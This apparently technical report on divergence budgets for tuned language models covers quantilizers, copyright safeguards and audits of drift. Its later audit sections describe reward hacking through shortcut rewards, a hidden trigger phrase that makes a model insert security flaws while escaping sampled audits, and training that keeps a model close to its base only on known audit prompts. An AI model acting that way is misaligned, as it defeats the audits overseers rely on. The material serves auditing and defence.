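Cohen and colleagues' remedy keeps the KL budget but changes the base. Their pessimistic imitator retains every hypothesis about the humans that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If one hypothesis assigns an action a probability of 20 percent and another assigns 0.1 percent, the imitator uses 0.1 percent. Where the hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks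 a human for help.

If the true description of the humans is among the retained hypotheses, no action has a higher probability under the imitator than under the humans. Each log ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log ratio to the humans, so

KL(tuned‖imitator) ≥ KL(tuned‖humans)

and any budget that holds for the imitator also holds for the humans. A developer can make the condition as likely as desired by retaining enough hypotheses, provided that the true one was in the original collection.

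The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops to ask. In the extreme case where the hypotheses disagree about everything, it can only ask. An earlier theorem by Michael Cohen and others shows that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time is finite. That would allow the agent, for instance, to ask with probability 1/√t at step t, which comes to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

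Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Several separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible. The remedy also doesn't make the KL limit stricter. If the humans do something harmful one time in 22,000, a tuned model can still do it routinely within a budget of 10 nats.

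### Quantilizers

A cap on the maximum density ratio closes that gap. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one way to use such a cap, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, such as what a human might do, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, we could draw 1,000 responses from a base model, keep the 100 highest-scoring ones, and return one at random.

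A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as its base does. So for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody thought to measure, the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the factors as 10 for the top tenth and 100 for the top hundredth. The cap also addresses an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough", which is that they might build a ruthless maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build one as its base is.

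The reverse KL of an exact quantilizer is ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. A KL budget of 2.3 nats alone would let a one-in-a-million action reach a probability of about 20 percent, while the quantilizer keeps it to at most ten in a million.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap has a higher expected utility. For example, best-of-10 sampling and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both have a maximum ratio of 10. If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the base mean, and the quantilizer averages 1.76.

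*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) separates true performance into the explicit reward and an implicit part that the designers left out. If the implicit part is never positive and averages −k under the base model, it lowers a quantilizer's expected performance by at most k/q. In the table, explicit rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.05.

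| q | Reverse KL | Average explicit reward | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base itself) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.76 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 5 | −2.3 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 3.37 | 50 | −47 |

As selection gets stronger, the reward grows slowly while the possible loss grows rapidly. The guarantee is best at a moderate q, but finding that q requires an estimate of k, the harm in the base model's behaviour that nobody has specified.

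The guarantee also depends on which effects the reward leaves out. Carey proves that if these omitted effects can be arbitrarily good but their harm is bounded, either copying the base or fully maximising the reward gives the better guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might stop doing something with great benefits that nobody had noticed. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where a modest improvement over a human is enough and where the instructions and demonstrations together contain everything important. It leaves open whether any pivotal real task meets these conditions.

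Carey's experiments tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a misleading reward, and the results were mixed. The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so they only approximated the theory. In all three tasks, they earned more true reward than agents that maximised the misleading reward. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the most selective quantilizer was much better at making a one-legged robot hop. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

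A quantilizer rarely uses a strategy that its base almost never uses. If a base model finds a certain proof once in a million tries, the top-tenth quantilizer will give it at most once in 100,000. Quantilizers also have trouble with long tasks. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately, the cap multiplies with each one, and after ten decisions at q = 0.1 a sequence of actions can be ten billion times likelier than under the base. Ranking whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but limits the agent's gain to what the top tenth of those plans can offer.

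### Near access-freeness

Researchers have worked out ratio budgets for language and image models most fully for copyright. Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, it lies within k bits of the safe model for that work (one bit is 0.69 nats). The divergence can be either the maximum log ratio or KL, with the guarantees described earlier.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be hopeless, so Vyas and colleagues use two. They divide the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two is then safe. The final model combines them in a way that depends on the divergence:

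- For the maximum ratio, it takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales. The budget it achieves is at most −log₂(1 − TV) bits, where TV is the total variation between the two models.
- For KL, it takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities and rescales. The achieved budget depends in a similar way on another measure of overlap, the Hellinger distance.

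Suppose each half-model recites its own memorised poem half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The TV between them is 0.5, so the budget is 1 bit. Both combinations remove the two poems completely, because each poem has zero probability under one of the half-models.

In an experiment with language models of 350 million parameters, the average budget was 0.228 bits per token for the maximum ratio and 0.058 for KL. If those averages held throughout a 500-token passage, the maximum-ratio budget would come to 114 bits. Each token carried about 3.2 bits of entropy, so a safe model would produce a given passage of that length with a probability of around 2^(−1,600). The budget would let that probability rise by a factor of at most 2¹¹⁴, to around 2^(−1,486), which is still negligible. Large budgets can therefore work for copyright, where the forbidden output is long and specific,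 but they would not work for a harmful action that takes one word, such as approving a payment.

A second algorithm draws responses from an ordinary model and rejects any response for which the log of the ratio between the ordinary model's probability and a safe model's probability exceeds a threshold. Vyas and colleagues tried it on an image generator trained on small photographs plus many copies of two images. A threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5 percent of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy of either image.

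The method seemed to reduce quality only slightly, but the results table compares the combined language models only with half-models, each trained on a different half of the data, and not with a model trained on all of it. The combined models predicted text slightly better than either half-model, with a loss of 3.16 or 3.13 compared with 3.2. The method needs more models, each trained on less data, when a work appears in several documents. If a work may appear in up to nine, it needs ten models, each trained on about a tenth of the data. Someone also has to find the documents that share protected text.

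*Anchored Decoding* (2026) addresses how to let a capable model write most of a text without exceeding the budget. It pairs a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text with a stronger one that may have memorised protected works. It mainly uses KL from the safe model, and the limit covers the whole sequence for every prompt, so a long answer gets no extra allowance. Because KL is an average, the combined model can stay within the limit and still make a few rare outputs much more likely than they are under the safe model.

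### Budgets do not cover repeated use

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* identifies two ways in which a near access-free model can still reveal its training data. In the first, the underlying training method stores each work under a description of its ideas. A user who enters only that description, with none of the protected wording, gets the work verbatim. The two-model construction does not prevent this because its budget varies by prompt. On such a prompt, the half-models' outputs barely overlap, and the budget becomes too large to provide a meaningful guarantee.

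The second problem remains even if the budget is small and the same for every prompt. Suppose a safe model answers each prompt with a fair coin toss, and the real model leans towards the correct value of one bit of a stored text. With a budget of 0.1 bits, the real model can give the correct value 53.6 percent of the time. About a thousand repetitions are enough to identify the bit with 99 percent confidence, and further prompts can reveal the rest of the text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves in general that a user can recover the whole dataset this way, however small the budget k is, with a number of queries polynomial in the length of the data and in 1/k.

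Any budget set per response lets the total divergence grow with the number of responses. A limit of 0.1 nats per answer allows 100,000 nats over a million answers. An attacker can also keep trying. The VA3 paper reports an attack that reliably drew infringing images from a protected model through repeated prompting, although that model's protection differed somewhat from Vyas and colleagues' algorithm.

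According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, the sharpest legal objection comes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere.

The paper's alternative is to put the limit on training, using differential privacy. This adds randomness so that including or removing any one document changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. The limit holds whatever a user later does with the model, even if they ask it a million questions. If the training data contains N protected works and each affects at most one document, the user's chance of copying is at most about e^ε × N times their chance with a model that never saw the work. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, that factor is about 30 million. The paper acknowledges that this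 makes the result mostly theoretical.

### Who sets a limit?

Cohen and colleagues describe industry practice in 2024 as a constant KL penalty per token, which discourages divergence but doesn't cap it. Many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. The target KL in early RLHF and the thresholds in Trust Region Masking are closer to budgets, but they served purposes other than limiting harm.

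Vyas and colleagues left the acceptable value of k to be decided for each application, since a poem and an image contain different amounts of protected material. They also left open how far courts, lawmakers or regulators would accept closeness to a safe model as evidence that a model had not copied.

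## Which measure works best for auditing a tuned model?

An auditor who compares a tuned model with its base usually wants to know what the model has lost and what it has newly learned to do. Forward KL suits the first question because it averages over the base model's responses, which include whatever has gone missing, while reverse KL suits the second because it averages over the tuned model's responses, which include whatever is new. However, forward KL predicted lost abilities very well in a small image experiment but much less reliably in language models, and the evidence for reverse KL comes from a simulation and eight comparisons between training runs. Both measures can miss a dangerous change entirely if the audit uses the wrong prompts.

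### Predicting lost abilities

Nobody can test everything a model could do before tuning, so Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a substitute for such testing that needs only prompts from the new task. They tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Among models with the same accuracy on the new task, those tuned by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability, as measured on six unrelated benchmarks.

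The researchers switched to a small image network because finding out which measure best predicts the loss took far more training runs than are practical with a language model. They first trained the network to classify pictures of clothes and to answer a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. They then tuned it on the digits alone, with about 500 trained networks and checkpoints for each of five methods, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes. Many different networks can be perfectly accurate on the digits. One might answer 0 to every even digit, while another might spread its answers over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

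The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each measure explains. The output measures were computed only on digit images.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, two measures (Fisher-weighted and spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, straight-line (L2) distance | 0.56 |
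| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

An idealised case suggests why the first three came out in this order. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the base network gives each of the five even digits as its answer equally often, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer 0 almost every time.

| Probability left on each of the other four digits | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
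|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.01% | 5.8 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

Forward KL nearly triples between the two rows, while the other measures hardly change. If the network keeps forgetting about clothes during that extra training, only forward KL will rise with the forgetting. Even so, an auditor who could measure only reverse KL would have done almost as well in this experiment.

Comparing a tuned model's weights with its base model's is an unreliable way to audit for forgetting, because the size of the weight change did not reliably predict whether a model forgot. Counting the changed weights doesn't help either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights untouched only because the 16-bit number format rounded small updates away. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same training produced equally good models without this sparsity.

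Their theory also offers a baseline for a drift figure, the minimum drift that the task requires. Suppose every response is either right or wrong and the base is right with probability p. The always-correct model closest to the base in reverse KL keeps the base's correct answers in their original proportions, at a distance of −ln p. If the base succeeds one time in ten, a tuned model needs at least 2.3 nats of drift on that prompt to succeed every time. It needs at least 0.75 nats to succeed six times in ten, by the two-outcome inequality.

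Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate this closest model exactly for the digits. Networks fine-tuned on labels drawn from it forgot even less than those tuned by reinforcement learning, which supports their view that the final distribution matters more than the training method. The appendix mistakenly defines the closest model by its forward KL, which is infinite for every model that never gives a wrong answer the base could give. The intended answer is still clear, because keeping the base's proportions among the correct labels also minimises the finite part of forward KL.

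In the image experiment, training steps that changed the model's answers on digits more also tended to point more towards higher error on clothes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for why a change measured on digits should predict worse performance on clothes.

### A weaker relationship in language models

The R² of 0.96 given earlier for Shenfeld and colleagues' work comes from the image network. The same kind of fit gave 0.71 for the Qwen models, and they attribute the lower value to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They compared the different measures only on images, so their work does not establish that forward KL beats reverse KL for language models.

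In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship. They tuned small Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They used three methods: fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers, fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers, and reinforcement learning. They estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. "Drop" is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

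| Base model and new task | Own answers: KL | Drop | Larger model's answers: KL | Drop | Reinforcement learning: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
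| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But of the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL had the larger drop in only two of the six rows. Comparisons between rows are also unreliable. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6. Across all 18 models the correlation is 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27 percent of the variation. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation only to 0.62.

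Keeping only the correct answers from a base model gives samples from the distribution that the theory identifies as the closest accurate model to the base. Yet fine-tuning Llama on its own correct answers produced a KL of 39 on MMLU and lowered its score elsewhere by 35 points. The tuned models evidently did not match the distribution that produced their training data, perhaps because they saw at most five answers per prompt. Since training on the base's own answers does not guarantee a small drift, an auditor has to measure the finished model.

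A third study found no consistent relationship. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used several methods to train models on new documents, which were invented news articles or biomedical texts. The table shows how KL on the training documents correlated with the loss of two other abilities.

| Documents | Model | Instruction following | Mathematics |
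|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| News | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the biomedical texts, three of the four correlations are negative, meaning that models that drifted more tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size for us to confidently distinguish it from zero, and none does. The study also measured drift slightly differently, as the average KL per token on documents that neither model had written, and the paper doesn't state the direction of the KL. So the study is weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' result, though it doesn't replicate their result.

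Together, the three studies support using forward KL on the new task as a warning sign. It separated gentle training from destructive training in the first two studies. However, it has not reliably ranked models within either group, and a given value seems to mean different things for different tasks.

### Which abilities to test first

KL alone cannot show how much ability a model has lost, so an auditor also has to test abilities directly. Results from Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest which ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles cut Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 49.9 to 24.5 in mathematics, from 80.7 to 65.8 in instruction following and from 78.7 to 69.5 in programming. None of the other four benchmark scores fell by more than 5 points, and one rose. An auditor who saw only the average drop of 8 points across all seven could miss that the mathematics score had roughly halved.

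The three abilities that suffered most were those that post-training had improved most. Across benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss from fine-tuning at between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and at 0.56 for a fourth. The reverse also happened on one reasoning benchmark, where post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56.5 to 47.4 and fine-tuning on the news articles brought it back up to 53.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state.

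Post-training usually also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so refusal should be among the first behaviors an auditor checks, although this study did not test it. The same finding is a reason to measure drift from both the pretrained model and the version its developers released, because a model that has lost its safety training may have moved far from the released version but closer to the pretrained one.

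Training a model on a narrow task can damage its other abilities, and an auditor who tests only the trained task would miss this. Chen and colleagues report that after supervised fine-tuning on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a general conversation test fell from 41.6 percent to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzle, it was 42.0 percent.

An auditor also cannot rely on the developer's assurance that training included a KL penalty. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one when fine-tuning on news articles, and the mathematics score still fell to 27.6. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning caused little forgetting with or without the penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

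A lower benchmark score can also exaggerate the loss of ability because, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, a model may know the answer but give it in a format learned from the new task. They checked this by comparing the model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after tuning. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and supervised fine-tuning 0.56, so formatting probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods. An auditor without access to the model's internal representations could ask the same questions in several formats.

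### Detecting new behaviour

For behaviour that tuning has added, the two directions of KL change places. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe a model that has learned a new trick as a mixture. With probability ε it does the new thing, and otherwise it responds as the base would:

π = (1 − ε)π0 + επ_new

Every response keeps at least 1 − ε of its base probability, so the ratio π0/π never exceeds 1/(1 − ε). Forward KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the base model's responses, so

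forward KL ≤ −ln(1 − ε)

For a behaviour that appears 5 percent of the time, this is 0.051 nats, whether the behaviour is a new greeting or a working cyberattack. Reverse KL also depends on how unlikely the behaviour was before. If the base produced it with probability q, much smaller than ε, the two-outcome inequality gives

reverse KL ≥ ε ln(ε/q) − ε

When ε is 5 percent, the lower limit is 0.49 nats for a behaviour that the base model showed once in a million responses and 1.18 nats for one it showed once in a trillion.

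Li, Woo and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves. The base is a single curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the tuned model adds a second curve of the same width that holds 5 percent of the probability. When the centres are 6 apart, their simulation gives a forward KL of 0.0505 and a reverse KL of 0.704, which is 14 times as large. The table extends the example to other distances, using the formulas for well-separated curves.

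| Distance to the new behaviour | Forward KL | Total variation | Wasserstein | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

Reverse KL grows roughly with the square of the distance because a bell curve's log-probability falls with the square of the distance from its centre. For language models, "distance" means only how improbable the behaviour was under the base, so a harmless but bizarre habit counts as far away, while a dangerous response that the base sometimes gave counts as near. The Wasserstein distance also grows, but it could reflect differences in meaning instead of improbability if someone chooses a suitable cost function. Chi-squared is about 10¹³ at a distance of 6, but an estimate from any practical sample would not come close to that figure.

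Tuning normally changes many things at once, so Li, Woo and colleagues also shifted the main curve sideways to represent harmless drift. They compared the measures with and without the new behaviour at a distance of 6.

| Harmless shift | Forward KL, without | Forward KL, with | Reverse KL, without | Reverse KL, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.819 |
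| 1.0 | 0.477 | 0.528 | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 2.051 | 2.000 | 2.624 |

The new behaviour adds about 0.05 to forward KL and 0.62 to 0.70 to reverse KL. In the last row, forward KL rises by 3 percent, which sampling noise could easily hide, while reverse KL rises by 31 percent.

An auditor would not see the "without" columns, though. A reverse KL of 0.745 could come from a small shift plus a new behaviour, as in the first row, or from a harmless shift of 1.22 alone. Measuring KL in both directions helps to tell these cases apart. The harmless shift adds equally to both, so the difference between them is near 0.6 in every row with the new behaviour and zero in rows without it.

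The difference between forward and reverse KL is only a clue to new behaviour, because a change in how random the model is also makes them differ, as Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling the width of the base curve, with no new peak, gives a reverse KL of 0.81 and a forward KL of 0.32. Halving the width swaps these figures. Tuning often makes models less random, which would raise forward KL and could hide a new behaviour from anyone looking only at the difference. Comparing the entropy of the two models would help to reveal the change in randomness.

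Lost behaviour produces the opposite pattern, as in the earlier example of a curve that covers only one of two peaks. Li, Woo and colleagues therefore call forward KL the monitor for forgetting and reverse KL the monitor for invention.

### A test on trained models

They studied this because developers often combine a reward for correct answers with a second reward, for instance for brevity, and the model may learn to earn the second by a shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B, when trained on the sum of the two rewards, learned to give bare guesses about nine tokens long. It solved 14 percent of mathematics problems within four attempts, compared with 48 percent after training on correctness alone.

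To find out in advance which reward to trust, Li, Woo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measured how far each copy had drifted on 256 new prompts. The second rewards were for short answers, negative answers, fast programs and programs that exit almost at once. All figures are in nats per token.

| Model and second reward | Reverse KL, second reward | Reverse KL, correctness | Forward KL, second reward | Forward KL, correctness |
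|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, short answer | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1.7B, fast program | 0.82 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| 1.7B, immediate exit | 1.11 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| 4B, short answer | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 4B, negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4B, fast program | 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 4B, immediate exit | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.038 |

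Reverse KL is higher for the second reward in all eight rows, by factors of 2.8 to 23. Forward KL gives a tie for short answers on the smaller model and the wrong order on the larger one. This is the best evidence so far that the direction of KL matters when auditing real language models for new behaviour.

The measure does not provide a threshold for alarm. The 4B model that learned to give correct mathematical answers drifted by 1.01 nats per token, more than either 4B model that learned a programming shortcut. Drift can be compared only between copies of one model that had the same amount of training on the same kind of task.

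The result also depends on dividing by length. Suppose the 1.7B model's answers averaged 9 tokens after training for brevity and 300 after training for correctness, lengths consistent with the main experiments. The totals would then be about 31 and 87 nats per response, and correctness, the trustworthy reward, would appear to cause more drift. Both calculations are valid. The total determines how much probability any one response could have gained, while the figure per token indicates how strange the text is at each point. An auditor looking for shortcuts has good reason to calculate both.

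### What a different divergence cannot fix

A divergence can only measure changes on the prompts the auditor tries. Suppose a tuned model behaves exactly like its base unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, which makes the model insert a security flaw into the program it writes. If the reverse KL on such a prompt is 50 nats and one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the average reverse KL over all use is 0.00005 nats. An audit with 10,000 typical prompts has a 99 percent chance of including no prompt with the phrase, in which case every divergence in this report would be zero, even the maximum density ratio.

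Larger samples are a poor remedy. The auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including one trigger, and an attacker could choose a phrase that never occurs in ordinary use. A vocabulary of 130,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10²⁵ five-token phrases. A more promising approach is to vary features that might serve as a trigger, such as dates, languages, user names and access to tools, and to search for inputs on which the two models disagree. If the auditor finds the right prompt, almost any of the measures will show the change.

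The developer should not know the audit prompts in advance. Otherwise, extra training could keep the model close to its base on those prompts while it changes elsewhere. This could happen without intent to deceive if a team reuses a public test set as its own check on drift.

A second problem is that large changes are often harmless and small ones dangerous. If tuning makes a model begin every answer with "Certainly", which the base model did 5 percent of the time, it adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the reverse KL of each response. If tuning also raises the rate of dangerously wrong drug doses from one answer in 10,000 to one in 50, this can add as little as 0.09 nats. Undoing the first change would then cut the measured drift by 97 percent without making patients any safer.

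The chain rule partly solves this problem by letting the auditor calculate the KL of the opening word separately from the KL of the text that follows it, and set aside differences that are plainly stylistic. But someone has to judge which differences those are. For harms the auditor can name in advance, it is simpler to label responses from both models and compare how often each harm occurs.

The third problem is that the result depends on which model is used as the base. Suppose a pretrained model helps with half of all requests for malware, safety training reduces this to 1 percent, and a customer's fine-tuning brings it back to half. The final model may not have drifted at all from the pretrained model, but its reverse KL from the safety-trained model on those requests is at least 1.6 nats. An auditor can't tell from either figure whether 1 percent was acceptable, so the audit also needs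 the actual rate of harmful answers.

Successive releases create a similar problem because, as with the iterative version of BOND, each update can be small while the total drift from the original grows large. An audit that always uses the previous release as its base would miss the total drift.

### What an audit report should state

Much of the disagreement over forgetting is hard to resolve because the studies measured different things under the name of KL. A reader can interpret a drift figure only if the report gives:

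- The exact base checkpoint, and the instructions and sampling settings for both models. A model can behave quite differently under the settings that its users will have.
- The direction, written as a formula such as KL(π‖π0), and the source of the text on which the auditor measured it. The word "forward" is not enough, since authors use it in both senses. A figure measured on fixed documents should not carry the same name as one measured on a model's own responses.
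- How the auditor chose the prompts, how many there were in each category, and the result for each category, since an overall average depends on the mix.
- Whether the figure is per token or per response, together with the average length of the responses from each model.
- The estimator, the number of responses per prompt and the standard error. This matters most for long responses, where some estimators are very noisy.
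- The worst cases as well as the mean.

A mean of 0.5 nats over 1,000 prompts might come from a drift of 0.5 on every prompt, or from 0.1 on 990 prompts and about 40 on the other ten. In the second case, the auditor should examine those ten prompts closely, and the report should print them with both models' responses. Percentiles also help, but the sample size limits what they can show. If none of 256 prompts exceeds a threshold, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1.2 percent of similar prompts would.

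Noise can also produce a false worst case. Suppose the true KL is 0.5 on every prompt and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, as with the simplest estimator in the earlier example of two normal distributions. The highest of 1,000 estimates would be about 3.7 by chance. The auditor should therefore draw new responses for the prompts with the highest estimates and report the new estimates. Even a confirmed maximum is only the largest drift the auditor found, so the report should also describe how the auditor searched and for how long.
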